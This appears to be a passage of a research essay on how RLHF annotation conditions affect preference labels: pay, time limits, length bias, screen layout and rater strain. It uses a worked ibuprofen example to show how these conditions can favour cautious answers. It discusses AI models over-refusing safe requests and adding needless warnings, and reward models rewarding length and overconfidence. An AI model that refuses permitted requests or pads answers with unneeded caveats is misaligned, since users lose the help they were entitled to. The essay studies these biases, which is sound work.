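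When annotators must explain their choice in writing, a safety caveat gives them an easy reason, such as "B warns about stomach ulcers." The direct answer's advantage is its brevity, and "A doesn't waste the reader's time" may feel like a weaker reason when a checker will read it. Annotators can also easily justify choosing a refusal of a harmful request or rejecting a refusal of a safe one. Written explanations might therefore favour caveats and well-placed refusals while discouraging over-refusal, though no study has tested this. Reading the explanations wouldn't show whether this happens, because Wu's participants wrote equally fluent explanations for answers they had rejected.

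According to leaked guides that Cox (2026) describes in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, OpenAI's contractors read a real ChatGPT conversation and summarise what they think the user wants before they rate and critique a set of answers. Writing the summary first could help them notice when an answer doesn't meet the request. Under one of the guides, help should be accurate, natural and "appropriately warm". Contractors must also escalate tasks with potential safety concerns, which gives them an alternative to rewarding the most cautious answer.

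### Pay and time limits in practice

Pay for this work varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the hourly rates that platforms advertise, and on 4 December 2026 it covered 3,988 open roles. For the typical kind of work open to US residents, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. Rates in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 to $300 an hour. These are advertised rates from a commercial job board, and workers may receive less or get no hours at all. Business Insider reported that one contractor, recruited by Uber to train AI at $150 an hour, never received any work, and that another lost an Uber job about a week after starting, in an email that gave no reason.

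*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, combined a survey of 160 US data workers with 15 interviews. The workers surveyed earned a median wage of $15 an hour, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and only 30% received pay for time when no tasks were available. Workers like these have a strong reason to avoid losing access to tasks. The figures may not represent preference annotators in general, because the union campaigns for better conditions and the sample included people who rate search results.

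Among workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. And 87% said they were regularly assigned tasks for which they lacked adequate training. In an earlier report from 2023, quoted by OSnews, Bloomberg described Google contractors who assessed answers on subjects as specialised as medication doses, with some deadlines as short as three minutes.

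At $15 an hour, a fixed payment of 75 cents for the ibuprofen comparison covers three minutes of work. An annotator who spends five extra minutes looking up the interaction with alcohol gives up $1.25 in other earnings. Hourly pay removes that cost only if the employer doesn't also enforce a time target. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* warns that time pressure leads annotators to rely on superficial features, one form of satisficing. Annotators can spot a refusal or a warning at a glance, but not a wrong dose. Short time limits should therefore make visible caution affect their choices more, but whether they favor the cautious answer depends on whether they see the caution as a sign of care or as unhelpfulness.

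Working fast can also be risky. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that contractors review other contractors' work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive words and very quick completion. Two of Cox's sources said people had lost their jobs over AI use. A contractor therefore has reason to avoid being noticeably fast or, where there is a time target, noticeably slow. That leaves little incentive to spend longer on a close pair than on an easy one.

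Contractors who let a chatbot choose for them may make the labels more cautious, because the AI judges in Pasch's study were more lenient than users towards ethical refusals. Other misconduct should affect the labels differently. One contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose at random and sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose. Random choices have the same effect as guesses by undecided annotators, and deliberately bad choices favour caution only when the cautious answer is worse.

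Raters may also find it hard to discuss with each other how employers treat them. Fortune (2025) reported a labour complaint alleging that GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, restricted workers' discussions after one of them circulated a union survey about pay and conditions. If raters can't learn from colleagues which mistakes employers punish, they have to guess at L and M.

### Could distress change the labels?

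Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that working conditions could affect preferences even when raters aren't thinking about penalties. They hypothesise that raters under sustained psychological strain come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation, and that delay redirecting the user to other help. They have no data showing this. Most of the evidence they cite of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and they acknowledge there is little about people who compare AI answers.

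They expect strained raters to prefer supportive engagement to a formulaic refusal on borderline messages, such as one in which a user expresses suicidal thoughts. This conflicts with the idea that annotators choose cautious answers to protect themselves. They also expect models trained on such ratings to validate more and redirect less, which could make referrals less common too. If fear leads some annotators to choose the refusal and distress leads others to choose the warmer answer, a project with both kinds of pressure might show little overall change.

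In one of their illustrations, 20% of labels come from strained raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose the validating answer. This raises that answer's overall win rate by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%, a shift of 0.12 in log-odds. They chose these values to show the mechanism, not to estimate its size. They also point out that the preferences of raters who share an employer and a schedule may shift together. If 1,000 raters worked in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their labels would carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters.

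Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit, part of which outsiders could run on public models. The most direct test compares each rater's choices with how much distressing material that rater has seen, so it requires a developer's records. The hypothesis gains support if preferences drift during a session as the share of distressing prompts rises, and if the drift remains after accounting for topic, model version and changes in the guidelines. Stable choices under the same controls would count against it.

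## Why do longer answers win, and how does length relate to caution?

An annotator can see which of two answers is longer before reading either, so length is easy to go by when time is short. Longer answers tend to win. Scale AI runs a chat platform that sometimes asks users to choose between answers from two unnamed models. According to the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other (a token is a word or part of a word) and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Users could also mark both answers as good or both as bad. If we leave out those ties and assume that the side of the screen made no difference, the answer that was 2,000 tokens longer won about 77% of the time (1.2 in log-odds).

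Such a preference favours answers with warnings and counts against short refusals, so it is easy to mistake for a view about caution.

### Content, effort or skimming

Longer answers may win because they contain more. People may also take length as a sign of effort, much as a teacher might with a long essay. Or they may skim, and so not notice that the extra text is padding. Skimming alone explains only why padding doesn't lose, so it has to combine with one of the other two explanations. Different tests would separate them:

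| Test | Content | Effort | Skimming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pad an answer with repetition | No gain, or a loss | Gain | No loss |
| Show the same text more slowly | No change | Gain | No change |
| Make people read every word | Useful additions still win | Some of the advantage remains | Padding starts to lose |

*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, by Stiennon and colleagues (2020), trained models on people's choices between summaries. Controlling for length reduced the measured gains in human preference, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). Singhal and colleagues (2023) traced part of the effect of training to the labels, where longer answers won more often, so reward models could learn to treat length as a stand-in for quality. Neither finding shows why people chose the longer answers.

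In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed an AI model to write answers to legal tasks at three levels of quality. Lawyers preferred the better answer in a pair 66.9% of the time, but it was almost always the longer one too. In a follow-up, 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of their pairs again, with the weaker answer replaced by a new version that was longer than the excellent one. If the excellent answer had 1,400 words and the original weaker one had 1,000, the target for the new version was about 1,800. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

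If being longer helped the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurt it, each effect was 13.3 percentage points, half the total fall in its win rate when the lengths were reversed. The excellent answer would then have won 57% of the time at equal length, so about two thirds of its original lead over an even split was associated with length. Yang and colleagues don't call all of this bias, because a model that has to write 1,800 words may add useful analysis as well as padding.

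Other details suggest that the lawyers used length partly as a cue. The better answer won 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest difference in length and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest, even though a larger difference allows for much more extra content. The lawyers spent a median of 1.92 minutes on a comparison, yet in half of the pairs the answers differed by about 600 words or more. Reading those 600 words alone takes two and a half minutes at 240 words a minute. Each answer appeared in two comparisons, so lawyers may have read some of them earlier, but many probably skimmed.

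Scale AI's votes offer some support for the effort explanation. In a regression that controlled for length and formatting, users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that users associate the wait with more thorough work, but notes that a factor missing from the regression could explain the pattern. In *compar:IA* (2026), the team behind the French government's chatbot arena raises the opposite possibility, that fast answers seem more fluent or reliable. The team also thinks that some users don't read both answers carefully, and that longer, more confident answers may beat concise or cautious ones. It did not measure these effects.

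None of these studies gave people an answer padded with repetition, which would be the cleanest test. Tripathi and colleagues ran a similar test on AI judges. When they made the losing answer wordier without changing its facts, the judges often switched to it.

How strongly people prefer longer answers also varies a lot. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI judges, people favoured longer answers most often in Hindi, choosing them 85.6% of the time when judging relevance. Length also had the strongest association with ratings of any feature in PRISM. But Oprea and Bâra found almost no difference in HH-RLHF, where chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. HH-RLHF combines two tasks, so a preference for short refusals of harmful requests could have cancelled out a preference for longer answers to ordinary ones.

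### The reasons annotators give

Annotators' written explanations give some idea of what they think about extra length. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released more than 40,000 comparisons in which annotators explained each choice in a sentence or two. The researchers searched these explanations for words about verbosity and found at least one in 31.2% of them. The share ranged from 21.7% for multilingual prompts to 38.0% for code, where the guidelines drew attention to whether the code had enough comments.

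The 31.2% includes both praise and complaints. "Comprehensive" and "thorough" are usually praise for detail and "verbose" is usually a complaint about it, but all three count as words for long answers. Similarly, "concise" is praise for a short answer, while "short" may be a complaint. Wang and colleagues did not report separate totals for praise and complaints. They also counted some remarks about length under other qualities, putting "redundant" and "unnecessary" under coherence and "missing" and "incomplete" under correctness. The figure therefore shows that annotators often think about length, but not whether it leads them to prefer longer or shorter answers.

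An analysis of the earlier HelpSteer2 data comes a little closer to separating the two explanations. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) used an AI model to classify what each justification discussed. The model classified 63.7% as discussing how informative the answers were and 19.7% as discussing how concise or focused they were, as the content explanation would predict. But someone who picked an answer for its length could easily call it "more informative", and the people in Wu's experiment fluently justified choices they had never made.

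A better analysis would record whether each remark is praise or criticism and whether the annotator chose the longer answer. Evidence that annotators chose longer answers for specific facts would support the content explanation. Vague praise such as "more detailed" for answers that only repeat themselves would suggest effort or skimming.

The HelpSteer3 justifications provide little evidence about safety caveats because of which requests the dataset covers. The guidelines told annotators to skip requests for unsafe content or for medical, legal or financial advice, so the ibuprofen question would not have been in the data.

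### Estimating the win rate at equal length

Instead of asking people for their reasons, researchers can estimate statistically how much length contributes to a win. AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. For Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, the question was how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression:

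logit P(m beats b) = (θm − θb) + φ tanh(d / s) + (ψm − ψb)γx

Here m is the model, b is the baseline, and θm − θb is the difference in their general strength. The difference in length between the two answers is d, and s is the standard deviation of d. Because tanh levels off near 1, each additional stretch of text matters less than the one before. φ measures how much length affects the judge. The last term accounts for prompts that suit one model better than the other, where γx is the difficulty of prompt x. To estimate the win rate at equal length, the researchers set d to zero and leave the other terms unchanged.

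Suppose that θm − θb is −0.2, φ is 0.8, the model's answer is one standard deviation longer, and the prompt term is zero. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76,

logit P = −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76 ≈ 0.41

and the model wins 60% of the time. At equal length only the −0.2 remains, and the win rate is 45%. The model looked better than the baseline because it wrote more.

The adjustment made it much harder to raise a model's score by asking for more detail. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. After the adjustment, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%.

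Chatbot Arena applied the same idea to human votes in 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added length and three kinds of formatting (headers, bold text and lists) to the Bradley-Terry model. Leaving out the formatting terms, it becomes

logit P(A beats B) = (βA − βB) + γ (LA − LB) / (LA + LB)

where βA and βB are the models' strengths, LA and LB are the lengths of their answers, and γ is the effect of length. Dividing by the total makes the difference relative. An extra 20 tokens count for 0.33 when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 500 and 520.

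Length mattered far more than formatting. When both were controlled for, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Scale AI's adjustment for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth place to tenth.

### Can the adjustment remove real quality?

An answer may be longer because it contains more information. If annotators choose the caveated ibuprofen answer for its information about stomach ulcers, a regression can attribute their preference to length instead of content. A model that often gives such information would then lose part of a lead it deserves. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example that explaining the reasoning may make an answer both longer and better.

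Corrections during training can do similar damage. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Bu and colleagues (2025) on two methods that weakened the link between reward and length, one of them by balancing answer lengths in the training data. Both methods also made predictions of people's preferences less accurate overall and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

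Adjusting AlpacaEval's scores for length brings its ranking of models closer to the one based on people's votes in Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, the correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98. If the adjustment had mostly removed things that people value, the rankings should have moved further apart.

But this reply is a better argument for adjusting AI judges than for adjusting human votes. The arena ranking that Dubois and colleagues used as their standard was based on votes that may favour length. The higher correlation suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favoured length more than people did, not that people were wrong to favour it. *PRIMEAPE* also found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 percentage points more than people did, although two smaller models favoured them slightly less. When people called a comparison a tie but the AI judge picked a winner, it picked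 the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

The adjustment also needs enough long and short answers from each model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that without them, the estimate at equal length may be wrong. This is likely to be a problem for refusals, because few are long.

Dubois and colleagues showed how badly length adjustment can fail by deliberately tricking their own method. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting set of answers won 3.7% of comparisons, but its adjusted win rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to brevity. When they limited the size of the length effect, the adjusted rate fell to 12.2%. The same error could inflate the score of a model that refuses too often. If most of its short answers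 are refusals, the regression may attribute their losses to length.

### One question, three answers

The ibuprofen answers show which comparisons can distinguish a preference for length from a preference for caution. The refusal has 6 words, the plain answer 10, and the answer with warnings 28. One hypothetical annotator cares only about length, and another cares only about caution.

| Pair | Prefers length | Prefers caution | Separates them? |
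| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal and plain answer | Plain answer | Refusal | Yes |
| Warnings and plain answer | Warnings | Warnings | No |
| Warnings and refusal | Warnings | Could be either | No |

The two annotators would choose differently only when comparing the refusal with the plain answer. Length cannot explain a win for the refusal, but if the refusal loses, annotators may have disliked its brevity or just wanted an answer. In Pasch's arena data, ethical refusals still did far worse after adjustment for length, so brevity probably explains only a small part of why refusals lose.

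The pair with the warnings is the more misleading one, because both annotators choose the same answer. To separate them, a developer could add a fourth answer that is as long as the one with warnings but has no caution in it:

"Yes, one ordinary dose is fine for most healthy adults, and you can buy ibuprofen in most pharmacies and supermarkets, usually as small tablets packed in a box."

It also has 28 words. Suppose that it beats the plain answer 55% of the time (0.20 in log-odds), while the answer with warnings beats the plain answer 60% of the time (0.41). Then about half of the warnings' advantage comes from length alone. The remaining 0.21 could be a preference for useful information of any kind. A fifth answer, with 18 extra words on how soon the tablet works and how long it lasts, would test that. If it does as well as the answer with warnings, annotators are rewarding useful information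 rather than caution.

A regression on existing votes could help separate the effects of length and caution if it included a measure of each. Li and colleagues mention common refusal words as a possible feature but did not include them in their analysis. In Pasch's data, answers with ethical disclaimers did worse than normal answers only after adjustment, so their extra length may have offset a mild dislike of the disclaimer itself.

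*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) analysed pairwise preferences between answers to clinical cases and found that the winning answers were longer but not safer. Preference was negatively associated with the qualities that matter most for safety. Longer case descriptions led to many more failures of accuracy and harmlessness, but refusals, abstentions and urgent referrals remained rare. Training on such preferences could produce longer medical answers without the warnings that patients need.

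How much reward models favor a longer answer may also depend on how it expresses caution. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that five high-quality reward models still had biases towards length and overconfidence. Both biases could raise the score of a long, confident warning. A hedge such as "probably, though I am not certain" might raise an answer's score a little by adding words, but lower it more by expressing doubt.

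### Matching lengths and telling annotators to prefer brevity

Developers can also address length before annotators choose, for example by showing them answers of equal length. The lawyers' results suggest that this could matter a great deal, since the excellent answer's estimated win rate was 57% at equal length, compared with 70.3% when it was longer. The 57% is a calculation, because Yang and colleagues reversed the difference in length and did not test equal lengths. Matching lengths also changes what annotators judge, since a developer would have to pad the plain ibuprofen answer or cut most of the warnings from the other one.

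The other way is to give annotators a rule. Annotators for HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 were told to favour the shorter answer slightly when two answers were otherwise tied, and those for HelpSteer2 were also told to penalise unnecessary verbosity. Neither project collected the same labels without the rule, so its effect is unknown. The examples in the HelpSteer2 guidelines may have weakened it. In two of the four that Wang and colleagues published, the longer answer wins and is praised in the sample justification for its additional information.

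A rule that ties go to the shorter answer also affects how often cautious answers win. Suppose 30% of annotators think the plain ibuprofen answer and the one with warnings are equally good, and the rest are evenly split. The answer with warnings wins 50% of the time if the undecided annotators guess, but only 35% if they all follow the rule, an interface bias of −0.62. If the same share considered a short refusal as good as the plain answer, the rule would produce a bias of +0.62. The rule would therefore work against useful warnings and in favour of curt refusals, although far fewer annotators are likely to consider a refusal tied with the plain answer.

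## What do experiments that change only the annotation screen show?

Nobody has measured how caution is affected by many features of the task, including the rule that ties go to the shorter answer. No published experiment seems to have changed only the screen while annotators chose between cautious and direct answers. Wu swapped answers to test whether people notice a switch, and the studies comparing ratings with rankings changed the annotators' task as well as the screen. The closest experiments concern hate speech, a driving game, summaries and a simulated robot. In several of them, changing the screen or the question shifted judgements by nearly as much as the 0.41 in the ibuprofen example.

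### One task on five screens

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned each of 917 US annotators, recruited through Prolific, to one of five versions of a task. The annotators judged whether a tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. All five versions covered the same 3,000 tweets and began with the same definitions and examples, differing only in the arrangement of the two questions.

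| Arrangement | Offensive language | Hate speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both questions on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

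Annotators who saw both questions on one screen applied the hate speech and offensive language labels least often. Among the ten possible pairs of screen versions, the largest difference in log-odds was 0.32 for hate speech and 0.30 for offensive language. A typical change of layout therefore had a smaller effect.

Kern and colleagues could not tell why the single screen produced fewer labels. Annotators may have ticked one box and moved on (satisficing). Seeing both categories together may also have made them focus on how the two differ, as Hsee and Zhang's work on distinction bias would predict. The hate speech button always came first on that screen, and the researchers wrote that they should have added a sixth version with the buttons reversed.

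They then trained BERT, a small language model, separately on the labels from each version. The models were about equally accurate when tested on labels from all five versions. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to tweets with and without the label, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech.

The models' predictions differed more than their accuracy did. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. For offensive language, alpha was 0.86 to 0.90 among the predictions of the four models trained on split questions, but only 0.68 to 0.75 between those predictions and those of the model trained on the single screen. Ordinary label noise can't easily explain why that one model differed from the other four. For hate speech, alpha between the models ranged from 0.75 to 0.84 and no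 single model differed clearly from the rest, so noise could explain more of the differences.

This experiment isolates the interface better than any other in this section, and it also measures the effect on trained models. But it is only indirect evidence about caution, because the annotators labelled tweets one at a time and never chose between two answers. Their labels are closest to those in projects where annotators judge whether an answer is harmful.

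### What annotators see beforehand

Kern and colleagues were following up an experiment that Jacob Beck and others published in 2022. In that experiment, annotators who answered the hate speech question first labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech, and those who answered it second labelled 39.3%. Changing only the order of the two questions produced another shift of 0.30 in log-odds.

The order of the items can matter too. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) cites Beck and others (2024) as reporting order effects in labelling hate speech and offensive language. One of the Estonian annotators, who was scoring how subjective texts were, noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to score the next ones lower than they otherwise might have.

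An annotator might find a short caveat helpful after reading several refusals, but fussy after reading several direct answers. If the developer shuffles the pairs for each annotator, no particular pair benefits from its position. But shuffling doesn't help if most of the answers in the project are refusals, because every annotator then judges caveats after reading mostly refusals.

Longer preparation may also change how harmful posts seem to annotators. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had 60 annotators read about a contested public situation, discuss it with a chatbot and check a summary of their own experience before rating ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Another 44 annotators went straight to the ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average harm rating was 3.12 with the preparation and 2.78 without it. "Clearly harmful" ratings made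 up 17.3% of the total with the preparation and 9.5% without it.

The annotators who had prepared might have guessed what the researchers wanted. Munir and colleagues take the greater disagreement among these annotators as evidence against that explanation, but it doesn't rule it out. The researchers also selected posts that people with different backgrounds would read differently, so the effect on ordinary material is probably smaller. A similar preparation stage could favour cautious answers by making annotators see more danger in direct ones. It could also make annotators more aware of how a refusal feels to the person asking, and a study of harm ratings can't show which effect would be larger.

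### Making people fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people choose so that their choices would match what a training method assumes. Most researchers who find a mismatch try to improve the method instead.

Participants learned a game in which they drive a van across a grid. They lose points for each move, earn points for coins, gain 50 for reaching the destination and lose 50 for hitting a sheep. They then compared pairs of short routes, usually three moves long. In some pairs, one route might pick up a coin but lead away from the destination, while the other loses points but gets closer. Someone who judges by the score so far prefers the route with the coin, while someone who judges by regret, meaning how far a route falls short of the best possible play, prefers the one that gets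 closer. An algorithm will misinterpret these choices if it assumes the wrong rule.

The researchers tried to move people towards each rule by displaying the relevant numbers beside the routes, training people to calculate them, or changing only the question. The table shows the share of choices that fit the intended rule.

| Change | Intended rule | People with the change | Fit without it | Fit with it |
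| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers on the screen | Score so far | 39 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Numbers on the screen | Regret | 43 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Score so far | 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | Score so far | 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Score so far | 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
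| New question | Regret | 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the numbers had a large effect even though nobody told participants to use them. A developer who displayed a risk score beside each AI answer might therefore lead annotators to choose the lower-risk answer more often without mentioning caution.

The new questions had less effect. Compared with the neutral "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" raised the fit with the score rule by 10 points, or 0.44 in log-odds, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" made no clear difference. In another version of the game, where tunnels moved the van to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage a third rule. By their main statistical measure, the question moved people significantly towards regret instead. A developer who rewrites a question to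 discourage needless warnings could likewise change something else, and would have to test the wording to find out.

These samples were small, and the researchers excluded many participants after assigning them to groups. In the experiment on questions, they removed 33 of 60 people, mostly for failing a comprehension test or choosing an obviously terrible route. They replaced those people, but the groups may no longer have been comparable.

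### Does this correct a bias or install one?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they are changing how people express their values, not the values themselves. If people choose by one rule and the algorithm assumes another, the algorithm will infer the wrong values even from sincere choices, so making the rules match corrects an error.

That is a reasonable description of the training in regret. Participants' choices already fitted that rule fairly well, and they rated how often they agreed with it at 6.3 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.2 for the score rule. Participants who had learned the score rule also answered a different question, "which path has the highest score so far?" Answering that question means calculating a score rather than stating a preference, so the training in the score rule looks more like teaching a habit.

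The researchers had set the game's true rewards themselves, so they could check whether each change helped. With most of the changes, the algorithm more often learned rewards that produced near-perfect driving. One exception was training people in the score rule and then having them judge routes in the same game. Their choices fitted the rule much better, but the learned rewards performed poorly. The researchers attribute this at least partly to a shortage of pairs in which one route ended early, a gap similar to the missing refusals at OpenAI.

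Developers of assistants don't have a true reward to check against. If they train annotators to reject answers with needless warnings, the annotators will probably follow the rule more often, whether or not the warnings they reject are needless. The rules in the experiment also matter less for assistants at present. They differ for sequences of decisions, but the differences largely disappear for single answers, which most language model training compares.

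### Two small tests of new interfaces

Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, gave six trained annotators at Google a new screen for judging summaries. It was easier to read and could highlight a chosen word wherever it appeared. Average agreement fell from a kappa of 0.59 on the old screen to 0.46 on the new one. But the task had also changed, from picking the best of five summaries to ranking as many of the top ones as the annotator chose, and the annotators had used the old screen for at least six months. Over the last 100 annotations, agreement recovered to 0.52. All six said the highlighting was useful, although one of them never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that employees may feel they have to praise a new tool, so it makes sense to measure what annotators do on a screen as well as ask whether they like it.

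*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested an interface that let ten experts compare groups of video clips of a simulated robot. The experts supplied 86.7% more preferences than they did with ordinary pairs in the same amount of time, because one judgement about two groups covers many pairs. They also made slightly fewer errors, 10.8% compared with 12.8%. The robots trained on these preferences earned more reward on average, but with ten people the difference wasn't statistically significant.

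Neither study involved refusals or warnings. Kompatscher and colleagues could count errors because they had told the experts to prefer the clip where the robot moved right and, if two clips were roughly tied, the one where it stayed high. An equally clear standard for caution is harder to write.

### The missing experiment

Comparing existing preference datasets can't replace an experiment that changes only the annotation screen, because the datasets differ in other ways too. Developers also publish too little about how they collect the data. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), who analyse RLHF as a kind of survey, read OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards and concluded that current disclosure is insufficient to evaluate deployed systems meaningfully.

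A direct test would use pairs of answers to the same prompt, one cautious and one more direct. Researchers would randomly assign annotators to a screen and keep the answers, pay, instructions and checks the same. They would measure the share of comparisons that the cautious answer wins on each screen. The interface bias, b, is the difference between the screens in the log-odds of a cautious win. *LLMAdBench* shows that the basic design is practical, because it collected judgements of the same answer pairs on the same interface with and without an advertising label.

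A good first contrast would be a forced choice against the same screen with a tie button. If researchers count each tie as half a win for both answers, the cautious win rates on the two screens should differ by

u(t − 0.5)

where u is again the share of undecided annotators and t is the share of them who click the cautious answer when they have to choose. With u = 0.3 and t = 0.7, as in the earlier example, the difference is 6 percentage points. This assumes that only undecided annotators use the button. The researchers should decide how to count ties before they see the results, since dropping them can change the answer.

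Researchers could test the question's wording and the tie button together by using four screens that show each of two wordings with and without the button. Every label then helps to estimate both effects. They could also test a screen that shows an AI model's suggested choice. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes a similar design for a different labelling task, with one plain screen and three that present suggested labels in different ways. Kern and colleagues expect people to rely too much on such suggestions, so a model that favours cautious answers could lead annotators to favour them more too.

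If each person judges the same pairs on both screens, researchers also need a group that sees the same screen twice, to measure how often people change their minds anyway. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who judged pairs again on the same screen favoured the same answer in 73.9% of cases where they had called it "much better", but in only 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better".

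All annotators should also see the same notice about how the developer will use their choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and others in which people who believed they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the behaviour they thought it should have.

### How many labels would it take?

Suppose that the cautious answer wins 50% of the time on one screen and 55% on the other, a shift of 0.20 in log-odds. If every label is independent, the number needed on each screen is

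n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.50) / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 1,560

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, which requires a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, an experiment would reach the threshold only about half the time, because estimates vary by chance. Adding 0.84 raises that chance to 80%, which is called 80% power. The middle term measures how much individual labels vary on the two screens. The last term is the squared difference, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many labels.

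Labels from the same person are not independent, though. Someone who dislikes warnings will reject them again and again, so their twentieth label adds less information than a first label from somebody new. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in labels that comes from lasting differences between people. If each person gives m labels, the required number grows by a factor called the design effect:

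design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each annotator gives 20 labels and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, which raises the requirement to about 3,050 labels per screen. The table shows other values of m with the same ρ.

| Labels per person | Labels per screen | People per screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,560 | 1,560 |
| 5 | 1,870 | 375 |
| 20 | 3,050 | 153 |
| 50 | 5,390 | 108 |

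The experiment needs at least 78 people per screen, however many labels each person gives, because extra labels from the same people don't provide information about what others think. This assumes that ρ is 0.05. If ρ were 0.10, the experiment with 20 labels per person would need about 4,530 labels per screen, so a small pilot to estimate ρ would be worthwhile.

Munir and colleagues got a p-value of 0.00004 for the effect of preparation when they treated all 1,040 harm ratings as independent, but 0.029 when they used one average per person. Kern and colleagues' annotators gave about 49 labels each, so with ρ = 0.05 the design effect is 3.4. After correcting for this, the largest gap in hate speech labels is still more than five standard errors. With the same kind of correction, the 10-point effect of the new question in the driving game, which came from nine people per group, shrinks to about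 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold for significance. These standard-error figures are rough because they don't account for the precision gained by having both groups judge the same items.

A useful experiment would also report the forms of caution separately, because a screen could lead annotators to choose caveats more often and refusals less often. If each person judged four pairs of each of the five forms, the design effect within a form would be only 1.15. With about 450 people per screen, the experiment could then detect a 5-point shift in any one form. It might need more people if annotators differ more consistently about one form, such as refusals, than about caution in general.

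The simpler version, with two screens and 3,050 labels on each, is inexpensive. The annotators' pay would come to about $4,600 at the 75 cents per comparison in the earlier example.

### When is a shift an error?

If cautious answers win 60% of the time on a new screen and 50% on the old one, the experiment shows that the screen affects annotators' choices, but not which screen gives better labels. Annotators using the new screen might be noticing dangers that those using the old one missed, or they might be rewarding unnecessary warnings.

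To tell these apart, researchers need a benchmark that records, for each pair, which answer is appropriate. Suppose that caution is appropriate in half the pairs and needless in the other half. Here are an old screen and two possible new ones:

| Screen | Cautious wins where appropriate | Cautious wins where needless | Cautious wins overall | Wrong choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | 70% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
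| New, version 1 | 85% | 35% | 60% | 25% |
| New, version 2 | 75% | 45% | 60% | 35% |

Both new screens have an interface bias of +0.41 relative to the old one, so a researcher who looked only at the overall win rate couldn't distinguish them. But version 1 reduces the number of wrong choices, and version 2 increases it.

For the ibuprofen question, a pharmacist could decide whether the warning belongs in the answer before any annotator sees the pair. Several experts should do this independently and give reasons. They also need to know whether the answer is for one healthy adult or for everyone who might plausibly ask. They shouldn't just pick a winner on one of the experiment's screens, because the benchmark could then share that screen's bias.

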